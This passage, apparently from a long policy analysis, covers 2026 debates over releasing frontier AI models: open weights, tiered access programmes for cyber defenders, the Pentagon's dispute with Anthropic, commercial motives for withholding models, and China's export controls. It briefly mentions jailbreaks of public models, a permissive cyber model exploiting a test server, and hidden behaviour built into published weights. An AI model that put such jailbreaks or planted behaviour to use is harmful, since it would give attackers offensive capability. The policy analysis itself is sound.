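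More testing before release would help, but it would not reproduce the variety of public use, so testers would still miss some problems. Reddie argues that a policy that assumes perfect safeguards may leave no room for useful frontier models. The June order could also discourage people from reporting faults such as jailbreaks, or make them more careful about whom they tell. Amazon's warning led within about a day to a worldwide shutdown of a product that Amazon itself was selling.

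The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault for every customer at once and check past requests for signs that someone exploited it. A developer that publishes weights can offer a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one. On the other hand, outside scientists can examine an open model's internal workings, which they usually cannot do through a hosted service. The Action Plan says that rigorous academic experiments often depend on access to a model's weights and training data.

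### When to publish the weights

Nobody can recall open weights, so publishing them needs a stronger case than offering hosted access does. The Biden and Trump administrations have nevertheless both supported open models. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting the open models then available, but recommended that the government watch for evidence of danger and prepare to act if it found any. A year later, the Action Plan went further and said that open models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards.

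Open weights address the allies' main worry because the US government cannot switch off a model that runs on computers in Seoul, but it also cannot keep the model from China. A Chinese laboratory can download an American open model without having to distil it. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration feared China was already benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The Action Plan also calls for stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation.

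Developers could limit this danger by publishing weights only when people can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities. If GLM-5.3 is as good at hacking as Anthropic says, an American open model that is no better at it would add little to what attackers already have, and would give allies an alternative to a Chinese supplier. In the meantime, developers could sell hosted access to stronger models.

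Under this rule, American open models would rarely be the most capable available, at least in fields such as hacking, but they might still attract users. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with what is typical for their size and time since release. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the typical number, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. Chinese open models led on general performance throughout this period, so many people evidently chose American ones for other reasons.

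## Should governments and defenders get the best models first?

A developer can release a model first to people who protect computer systems, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. This is a middle option between withholding the model and releasing it to everyone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called it "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) and described three versions for rising levels of danger. A developer would offer the safest tools to everyone and encourage defenders to use them, check customers before giving them riskier tools, and limit the most dangerous ones to a few vetted defenders.

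Armed forces and spy agencies also want early access, for partly different reasons. A water company uses an early model to fix flaws in its own systems. An intelligence agency may do the same, but it may also want to exploit flaws in other countries' systems, which works only while those flaws remain unfixed. If such an agency gets a model first, the state may become stronger without its citizens' software becoming any safer. The phrase "defence-only" can describe early access for either the company or the agency.

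### How the programmes work

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is close to the strictest version of giving defenders the best models first. Anthropic says that in April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive security work, and promised to share what it learned. The partners search their own code, write patches, check new software before release and stage mock attacks on their own systems.

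In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Every organisation in it had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

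OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards. Defenders who pass identity checks get a version that refuses fewer security requests, although it still refuses to help steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests.

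OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model would not write an exploit. The trusted version wrote one, with instructions, but declined to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it, broke into a test server and read its system information.

The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to be more permissive, so moving up the access tiers removed restrictions more than it added capability. This makes it easier to admit many users, but an attacker who jailbreaks the public version gets most of what the restricted one offers. Under Glasswing, the public had no version of the model to jailbreak until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

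By August OpenAI was offering this access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers riskier tasks such as staged attacks. Red now includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find unknown flaws and combine several into one attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Security companies and consultancies such as Cisco and Accenture can use the models on behalf of their customers, who do not get the models themselves, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

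In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models available only to US government agencies that work with classified information. These models refuse less often when handling classified material.

### Who gets in

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had invited about 200 by June, and Daybreak had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. The companies chose these users themselves at first, but both partner lists have reportedly needed government approval since July, as Constantin noted.

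Foreign organisations have had the least reliable access. The telecoms company BT became the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly, Hale reported on 10 June in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026). A few undisclosed Indian organisations had also gained access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department's order barred foreign access, and selected American organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5, according to Edwards's *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access* (2026). A foreign bank that had planned its repairs around the model would have had to stop, even if American customers depended on its systems.

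Cost is a further problem for small organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks, local governments and maintainers of open-source software. The offer starts in the United States, where eligible organisations could apply in September, and OpenAI said it would extend it to partner countries later.

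The $1 billion consists of credits, access and training, not cash, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out. OpenAI announced it on the day it shipped GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for hacking ability. A utility that signed up that day got cheaper help and fewer refusals, but little or no head start.

American government bodies have the easiest route to access. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified body, from federal departments to tribal governments, qualifies for Daybreak Blue at half price. Allied governments have no such guarantee. American bodies must request Daybreak Red separately.

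Access now depends less on invitations. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, through programmes that verify security and life-science users. Large business customers can also use it through Claude Security, which scans their code. Organisations still cannot get the model for general office work or programming.

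### What is a head start worth?

Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws the day they receive a model and patch half of the remaining ones every 30 days. They have 500 left after 30 days, 250 after 60 and 125 after 90. If attackers get the model on day 90, defenders will have patched seven-eighths of the flaws. More generally, if defenders patch half the open flaws every *h* days, a head start of *d* days leaves 1,000 × (½)^(*d*/*h*) open.

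The result depends heavily on how fast defenders work and whether they really are alone:

| Change to the example | Flaws open when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| None | 125 |
| Defenders need 60 days to patch half | 354 |
| Someone leaks access to attackers on day 30 | 500 |
| Defenders need 60 days, and access leaks on day 30 | 707 |
| Partners never examine the programs that contain 200 of the flaws | 300 |
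| State agencies keep the model for the first 30 days and report no flaws | 250 |

The last row assumes that the public release date stays the same, so giving agencies time with the model leaves defenders with less. Trump's June order allows such a 30-day period for agencies, but it does not stop them from reporting what they find.

Even 125 flaws may be too many, since an attacker may need only one. At the original rate, defenders would take about 300 days to patch almost all of them.

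Real patching of open-source software has been far slower than in the example. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found. On 2 November it stood at:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. This figure somewhat understates their speed, because many of the 5,087 reports were recent, and the 3,225 that skipped the outside review may include false alarms. However, a patch protects users only after they install it.

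The backlog is also growing. In about two months after Garrity reviewed the figures, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more suspected flaws, while maintainers patched about 200.

These maintainers had a head start of more than 90 days over anyone relying on open models. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, more than 140 days after Glasswing began. If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos, exclusive access to that class of model ended before most of the reported flaws were fixed. Some attackers had access sooner if officials were right to suspect that a China-linked group had reached Mythos by June.

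Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Anthropic says Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. These companies employ the people who write the fixes, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

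Some of this work did not need a restricted model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the number that open-source maintainers had fixed by November from all of Anthropic's reports. The flaws may have been easier to find, since Anthropic says public models miss the most sophisticated ones. Still, the comparison suggests that open-source projects would benefit more from having more people to check reports and write patches than from a longer exclusive period. ITPro reports that OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have started a similar programme, Patch the Planet, and that more than 30 projects have joined, including Python and cURL.

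### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defenders ask for early access so they can fix software. The Pentagon already had access to Anthropic's models, under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025, and wanted the company to stop limiting how the department could use them.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

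In response, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

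Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It sued in San Francisco over a designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law on military purchasing (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*), and in Washington over another made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
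| 8 April | Washington appeals court | Judges refuse to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin strikes down the designation under the purchasing law |
| 25 September | Washington appeals court | Judges uphold the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the 2018 act. He considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new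 technology, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that its supplier will not forbid a lawful use halfway through. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on.

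Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it. This seems right as an answer to the argument about dependence. Worry about a supplier's conditions is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell contractors what they may use in unrelated work. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

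The September decision may not be final. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

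If the ruling stands, a developer that gives the military its best model first may be unable to attach conditions without risking a blacklisting. Because outsiders cannot see how agencies use a model in secret work, the company's contract may be one of the few limits on that use beyond the law. That limit is imperfect, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the American military may do. Congress could instead set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would give commanders certainty without leaving the choice to Hegseth or Amodei.

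### Favouritism, power and outside checks

A place on a partner list is valuable, and whoever controls the list can use it to reward friends. A security company with Daybreak Red can offer customers work that smaller competitors without access can't match. Anthropic has published a criterion for choosing partners, the number of people an attack could affect. That criterion favours the largest suppliers, but the government has published none for the lists it approves. In August, Democratic senators requested protections for developers, such as notice and an appeal, which would also make it harder to favour partners unfairly.

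The programmes also concentrate knowledge of how to break into other people's systems. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws for Anthropic, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this outside review. Some of the remaining flaws were already known or not worth fixing. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its reviewers hold many other confirmed flaws that they have not had the capacity to report. Anyone who stole a list of these flaws would not need Mythos to find them. This is a reason to report flaws quickly, and to stop searching for more when maintainers cannot keep up.

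Outsiders have trouble checking whether this secrecy improves security much. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company did not change them. But outsiders cannot tell from the hashes whether a flaw was serious or what Anthropic left out.

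Garrity found problems with Anthropic's published numbers that hashes do not solve. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also cites a case in which Mythos reported five flaws in the widely used program cURL, and cURL's lead developer confirmed only one as a vulnerability. He still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

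Independent testers could settle some of these doubts if they were among the first users. There are few of them, so including them adds little risk of a leak, and they have no products to sell with the model. Anthropic listed safety testers among its priorities for expanding Glasswing, but the White House's request about British testers works against giving testers early access.

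## Do AI companies gain or lose when models are withheld for security reasons?

A company that offers its best model only to defenders or officials can't sell it to anyone else, so withholding usually costs money. But the company also gets something in return, and if that is valuable enough, the company has a commercial reason to agree that a model is too dangerous to sell, even if the danger is small.

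### What a company loses and gains

The largest loss is usually revenue. Kahn (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If a single model earned a tenth of that, each month off the market would cost the company more than $500 million. Some customers would also move to a competitor and stay there, since coming back would mean rebuilding their products again. With fewer users, the company would learn less about what its model does badly.

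Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that government intervention also makes releases slower and harder to predict. Investors care about this. When the June order arrived, Anthropic had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as an existential threat to the company.

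Against these losses, a company can set four gains, apart from the publicity that an unreleased model can attract:

- Less copying: competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query.
- Computing power: chips that would have answered customers' questions can train the next model or run experiments.
- Contracts and goodwill: officials may reward a company that cooperates. OpenAI (2025) proposed such an exchange in a submission to the White House. Companies that joined a voluntary federal testing programme would get an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier models.
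- Rules that burden competitors: if officials decide that a kind of model is too dangerous to give away, companies that publish open weights can no longer undercut those that sell access.

Whether a company gains or loses by withholding a model depends on who its customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the market into businesses, consumers, governments and the company's own internal use. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so a reputation for caution can help a company sell to them. Consumers often cannot judge how safe a model is. Internal use brings in money only indirectly, for example by improving the company's advertising, and outsiders see little of it.

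### When does pressure change the decision?

Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from selling a new model. Withholding the model would free up computing power worth $30 million to the company's own research and prevent copying that would cost it $20 million. The company releases the model because withholding it is worth only $50 million.

Officials then ask it not to. Refusing has a political cost, such as a lost contract or a hostile order. If that cost is 30, release is still worth 70 and the company refuses the request. If the cost is 60, release is worth only 40 and the company withholds the model. The company releases when:

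*sales* − *political cost* > *copying avoided* + *computing freed*

With these numbers, a political cost above 50 reverses the decision. A one-in-four chance of an order that would cost the company 200 already has an expected cost of 50, so officials can change a company's mind with a threat they probably won't carry out. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios after the June shutdown.

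The amount of pressure officials need varies a great deal with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Value of releasing now | Value of complying | Political cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | Above 50 |
| Trusted partners pay 40 for the withheld model | 100 | 90 | Above 10 |
| Officials ask for a delay that costs a tenth of the sales and brings a tenth of the gains | 100 | 95 | Above 5 |
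| A competitor sells an equal model and takes customers worth a further 60 | 100 | −10 | Above 110 |
| The freed computing power is worth 90 | 100 | 110 | None |

Officials need little pressure to get a developer to accept a short delay or a release limited to selected partners, which may help explain why OpenAI accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6 that it disliked. They need much more pressure to hold back one company while its competitors keep selling, because that company can lose customers to them. Restricting every developer at once removes most of that extra loss, since customers have nowhere else to go.

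In the last row, the company would withhold the model without any request. Government pressure therefore changes the outcome only when release is in the company's commercial interest. When withholding serves that interest better, the company loses nothing by complying with a government request and gains a more respectable reason for its decision.

The rule leaves out the harm a model might do to other people, because a company does not automatically pay for that harm. The CNAS paper recommends that legislators settle in advance who is liable when someone misuses an AI system. If the company in the first row expected to pay 60 in damages, it would withhold the model on financial grounds alone, and officials would not have to choose which companies to pressure.

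### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how talk about security changes what a government may do, and called the process securitization. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), it begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

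In the theory, the declaration is itself an act, as saying "I do" at a wedding makes a person married. This helps explain why a society may accept extraordinary measures against terrorism but not against traffic accidents, which kill far more people in a typical year. The theory does not imply that the threat is imaginary, but critics complain that it understates real dangers, and some argue that governments should securitize climate change so that they act fast enough.

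The events of 2026 fit the theory fairly well. In April, Dario Amodei told officials that Mythos endangered computer systems on which the country depends, and they largely believed him. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared a threat from foreign military intelligence, and his letter to Anthropic was the exceptional measure. Many security experts rejected Lutnick's claim, but this made no difference at first because the officials who had to agree with him already did.

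*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threats from risks. A threat has an identifiable enemy and seems to justify secrecy and unusual powers, while a risk is a more diffuse danger that officials can manage with safety margins and regulation. The paper coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. Passages about adversaries overlapped with the theme of militarization 18 times and with regulation only once. The sample is small and predates the 2026 interventions, but the distinction fits them. Trump's June order set up testing, which is a way of managing risk, while Lutnick's letter ten days later named hostile countries and imposed a ban.

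People who suspect that companies use security as a cover for profitable secrecy can draw on this theory. A company that keeps a product or its methods secret to frustrate competitors would normally have to defend that as a business decision. If officials accept that the secrecy protects the country, they may stop asking who profits. Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026), a commentary on trade and technology disputes, warns that governments that treat competition as a security matter can no longer tell vital interests from those of established companies. However, the theory explains only how such a cover could work, and a sincere speaker would go through the same steps as a cynical one, so the suspicion needs separate evidence about what companies have done.

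### Evidence that security arguments serve business

OpenAI's 2025 submission is the clearest example of a company mixing security arguments with commercial ones. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI called the company "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. OpenAI's list of possible security requirements for data centres in friendly countries included a ban on Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. It also urged officials to judge export policy partly by the size of the market American companies could win.

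The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that opposes most restrictions on digital trade, called this protectionism presented as a defence of democracy. It denied that the Chinese state subsidises DeepSeek or controls how people use its models. It also objected that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's app, which runs on computers in China, with its model, which anyone can download. The objection is sound on privacy, since a company that runs the model on its own computers need not send any data to China. Manipulation remains a concern, however, because a developer could build hidden behaviour into a model's weights before publishing them.

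OpenAI also cited DeepSeek to argue that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted works. Without that freedom, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to support policies they had sought before the company was widely known. If a company already wanted a policy before it had a security reason for it, security probably isn't its main reason.

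A year later, OpenAI complained to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The complaint is mainly commercial, although the copied capabilities may also matter to security.

These documents show that OpenAI used security arguments to seek commercial advantages. The documents are weaker evidence that it wanted to withhold its own models, because it asked for help selling its models to as much of the world as possible.

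In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full weights in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own version. OpenAI had no significant product to protect in early 2019, so it is hard to find a commercial motive for the staged release.

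OpenAI's security reasons for withholding models became harder to separate from its business interests as it began to sell access to them. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through hosted access, saying that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off users who abused the model. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it refused to describe the model's size or training methods, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. The security argument for closed weights can still be correct, but after 2019 it also suited OpenAI's business.

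### Accusations of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules for their own benefit at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge returned in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed American developers and the administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit when officials scrutinise open ones.

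Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google held back at first but later signed; Anthropic did not. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, which he thought would not stop criminals. He conceded that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition but said "that has never been my goal", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

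The first two of those policies would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third would also apply to Anthropic, though a small developer might find the tests harder to afford. Forlini notes that the companies that signed the letter had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and the software company Replit, which builds on other developers' models, would benefit if they were cheaper. Everyone in this dispute has a financial interest, so that alone is not enough to discredit an argument.

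Sacks has also accused Anthropic of the opposite, saying in June 2026 that it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic could in principle exaggerate the dangers of other companies' models while playing down the dangers of its own, but Amazon's jailbreak is weak evidence that it has done so.

Lobbying budgets are weak evidence of AI companies' motives. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1 million and Meta $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter on subjects that included export controls and safety standards. But the company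 was in disputes with the Pentagon and then the Commerce Department in those months, so it had reason to lobby against restrictions as well as for them.

### Amazon's part in the June shutdown

A company can also gain when the government withholds a competitor's model. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to the June shutdown, and that some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched". Amazon develops its own models and might have welcomed a setback for a stronger rival model.

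However, the commercial explanation is weak. Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain, since it was a major investor in Anthropic and also sold Fable 5. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask the company about security risks.

Nobody has publicly identified the other companies that called officials. If some were competitors with no stake in Anthropic, their motives would deserve more suspicion than Amazon's. Whatever the callers intended, companies now know that a private warning can help take a competitor's best product off the market in about a day.

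### Evidence that companies accept losses

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it does not sell its models, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. An executive put the effect on revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Amodei later put it at "several hundred million dollars" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He was then resisting the Pentagon's demands and had reason to stress his company's sacrifices, and no outsider has confirmed either figure.

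Even the lower estimate, a loss of $200 million to $300 million, would have been roughly 4% to 6% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at a little over $5 billion a year. No law required the company to turn these customers away.

The ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) warns that Chinese-controlled firms could be forced to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could distil Anthropic's models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies". Anthropic would have gained financially only if the ban prevented copying worth more than the lost revenue, which seems doubtful because Chinese developers continued to reach Claude through fraudulent accounts.

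OpenAI and Anthropic have also objected when the government restricted their own models. OpenAI opposed long-term government control of its customer list. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the June order would stop nearly all new frontier models if officials applied it to every developer. These objections are evidence against the idea that developers generally welcome enforced secrecy, but they are weak evidence of public spirit, because a company that wants to sell its model would object anyway.

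According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wrote days before the June order that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. He was asking for a power that officials could use against his own company, though under rules that the June order lacked.

### Telling sincere secrecy from convenient secrecy

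A few tests can help outsiders judge a company's motives. One is whether it accepts a cost that the restriction doesn't repay. Another is whether it lets independent people check the danger. A third is whether the secrecy ends when the danger does. The cases give mixed results:

| Case | Cost to the company | Outside check | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Small, as it had little to sell | Outside researchers studied the model | Full release after nine months |
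| GPT-4's training methods (2023) | Little or none | Promised, to third parties it did not name | No date |
| OpenAI's proposed ban on some Chinese models (2025) | None | Government tests of foreign models | No date |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers (2025) | Hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own account | None | No date |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Two months of public sales | British institute and academic benchmarks | Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards |

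The secrecy around GPT-4 looks the most convenient for the developer, while the decision to withhold Mythos Preview looks fairly sincere. Even with Mythos Preview, a shortage of computing power may have meant the developer had less to lose by waiting, since officials cited limited capacity when they opposed adding more partners.

Cost is the easiest of these tests to misread, because a company may accept a loss this year to weaken a competitor next year. Outsiders need to consider what it expects to gain later as well as what it gives up now. Outside checks are more reliable because they test the claim that the model is dangerous, and the company's motives don't determine whether that claim is true.

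Anthropic and OpenAI differed over such checks in Massachusetts in July 2026. Anthropic endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a later version without these requirements. Anthropic's support could be self-interested, since it can afford tests more easily than a start-up can, but this suspicion is weaker when a law spares small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which Anthropic also supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

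These tests work poorly for a model that a company uses only internally. Nobody can estimate the sales the company gave up, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. The CNAS paper therefore recommends legally requiring companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, especially those from models they use internally.

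## How does China control its own AI developers and their releases?

Several Chinese government bodies control AI companies for different reasons. The internet regulator decides which chatbots the public may use and checks them mainly for political content. The Commerce Ministry tries to keep valuable technology in the country, and the state planning agency can stop foreigners from buying an AI company. Models' dangerous abilities, such as hacking, played little part in these controls until October 2026. Even then, the government proposed to keep letting companies publish the weights of most models.

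### Registration of public AI services

A company must go through the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Under generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register. Its answers must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state or damage national unity. The rules also forbid discrimination and violations of privacy.

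Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. To prevent excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5% of a further set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

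Later rules added to this system without changing its focus. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants faster progress on AI legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

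The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research or offers only to users abroad. They therefore give officials little control over a dangerous model that never reaches the Chinese public.

### The technology export catalogue

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. A 2020 revision added the technology for recommending content to individual users, which gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business. Items with both civilian and military uses fall under a separate licensing system, as *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, explains.

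On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with others in medicine and solar power, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The Commerce Ministry invited public comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). It explained its reasons in a question-and-answer published by the state broadcaster, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026).

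Part of the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools against infrastructure, defence and government systems.

Most of the draft is about loss of technology. It covers model training, large computing clusters and AI chip design. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who say the country now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to keep core technologies from leaving.

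玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, says the draft would ban exports of models of any size trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data most important to national security. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, as would AI agents above a certain level of performance. The draft would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

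According to the commentary, the draft's numerical thresholds include more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the figure used in the original US FRONTIER Act), more than two trillion parameters (which Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds), and a place among the world's ten most capable models. A company can work out the first two for itself, but the third depends on its competitors and on who does the ranking.

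The draft treats the various ways of taking a restricted model abroad very differently:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
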